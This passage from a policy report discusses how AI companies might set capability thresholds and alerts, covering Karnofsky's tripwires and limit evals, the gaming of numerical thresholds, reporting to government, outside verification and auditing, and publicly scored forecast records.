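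Intermediate alert levels would depend on results that a company can collect safely, such as how quickly novices finish a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct them. The company would commit in advance to how it would respond to each result. After a worrying result, it would have to act or justify not acting, even if it had not proved the danger.

However, help with one step may add little to the overall danger. Suppose a novice has to complete five independent steps and has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. A model that raised the chance for one step to 80% would quadruple the overall chance, but only to about 0.13%. An alert about that step could justify a meeting or a cheap safeguard but would be a poor reason to halt the model. The proposal also leaves specialists to choose the levels. If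 every new model soon passes the lowest level, passing it will no longer give officials useful information.

### Tripwire capabilities

In Karnofsky's proposal, a tripwire is an AI ability that would trigger costly safeguards, and a delay if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky suggests six, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research. Each had to fit a plausible account of how harm would occur and, without strong safeguards, have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in harm or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

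Karnofsky would pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test a company could run in practice. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeded might still be unable to cause a disaster, but no practical test could show this, so he thinks the company should assume the danger may well be real and act. Easier tests could still clear weak models, since a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval.

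This accepts some false alarms in exchange for a clear point for ending the argument. But hard tests are slow and expensive, and a company that waits for one may act too late unless it has already taken cheaper steps. Karnofsky also leaves enforcement aside and calls the list a sketch that needs much more evidence. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason for people without such ties to set the final thresholds, even if the criteria are right.

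Vague thresholds leave companies room to reinterpret them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at 25% for how well it quantified its thresholds. Only one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, was fairly precise, and Anthropic hadn't explained how it would measure that acceleration.

A numerical threshold is easier to check, but also easier to game. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares AI companies to banks, which must hold more capital when their assets are riskier. Banks that used their own models to calculate the risk chose favourable assumptions, so regulators required a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar check on AI companies' own risk figures, along with safeguards that tighten gradually as capabilities grow. With gradual safeguards,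 a company gains less by staying just below a threshold, but it is also harder to say when an alert has occurred.

A company can also move a threshold after seeing a result, as Google's framework allows. A partial remedy would be to apply any change only to later models and publish the reason for it. The company could then correct a bad threshold, but couldn't use the change to release the model that had just crossed it.

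### Reporting to government

*The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and incidents, with protection for employees who speak out. Without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. In Mehta's version, a government clearinghouse would receive the reports and pass each one to a group of specialists in the relevant area, such as cyberattacks or biology, who would already have a plan. The clearinghouse could also notice when several companies reached the same capability at once, which no single company could see.

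Experts broadly support having companies notify the government when a model exceeds a capability threshold. This proposal scored 1.04 in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Notifying an independent public body scored 1.33 among people outside the private sector but 0.5 among those in it.

Reporting to government takes little effort, so the threshold for it can be low. Early private notice can also give defenders time to prepare, as when governments received the cryptography findings of December 2026 before the companies spoke publicly. But test scores are hard to translate into a level of risk, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges, and officials who receive dozens of them without an explanation may soon stop reading them.

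A more serious objection, which Mehta raises, is that the government may misuse the reports. It could use safety reporting as a cover for monitoring what the companies' models can do, or punish companies that are out of favour. He suggests legally limiting how officials may use the information and having the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. In the United States, the agencies he has in mind don't yet have the power to require these reports, so a first version would have to be voluntary.

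### Outside verification

Of the 98 statements in the survey, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Mengesha and colleagues note that there is still no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and that disputes over this can block action.

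Some companies accept the principle. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require leading developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would include outside testing and evaluators working inside companies, but still opposed a general pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord in September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers audits, internal controls and board oversight but is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

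An outside evaluator is most useful for running the second test in the two-stage example. An evaluator who only reruns the company's test will probably repeat its mistakes, so the evaluator needs different methods and enough access to use them. Mehta would weight each hour of testing by the tester's access and reduce the weight further for testers who are less independent. An hour with full access to a model's internal workings would count as one hour, and an hour of sending it questions from outside would count as 0.2 hours. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. A company could still raise its total by adding easy hours.

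*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a badly chosen threshold for audits could encourage auditors to produce many poor ones. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason not to annoy it. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor and billing the company, but verification would still take time. Verification is therefore better suited to decisions about halting or releasing a model than to a first alert to officials, which shouldn't have to wait for an auditor to agree.

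### Published records of past alerts

Grace's remedy for crying wolf is to keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them. A company could do this by attaching a probability and a date to every alert. One common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a company's next model really has a 30% chance of reaching a capability threshold. The table shows the average score for three possible alerts.

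| Stated probability | Average score |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.57 |

A company does best under this system by forecasting honestly, because the system penalizes exaggeration heavily and also penalizes playing down the danger. A 30% warning that comes to nothing is then no disgrace, which is the change in attitude Grace wants.

But a company issues so few alerts that its record could mostly reflect luck for years. The company also influences the outcome by choosing the tests and when to run them, and it could improve its average by adding easy predictions. An outside body could limit this by choosing the questions and judging the answers. The record would work best for predictions about capabilities, which experts can often check within months, and badly for predictions of harm, because safeguards may prevent the harm.
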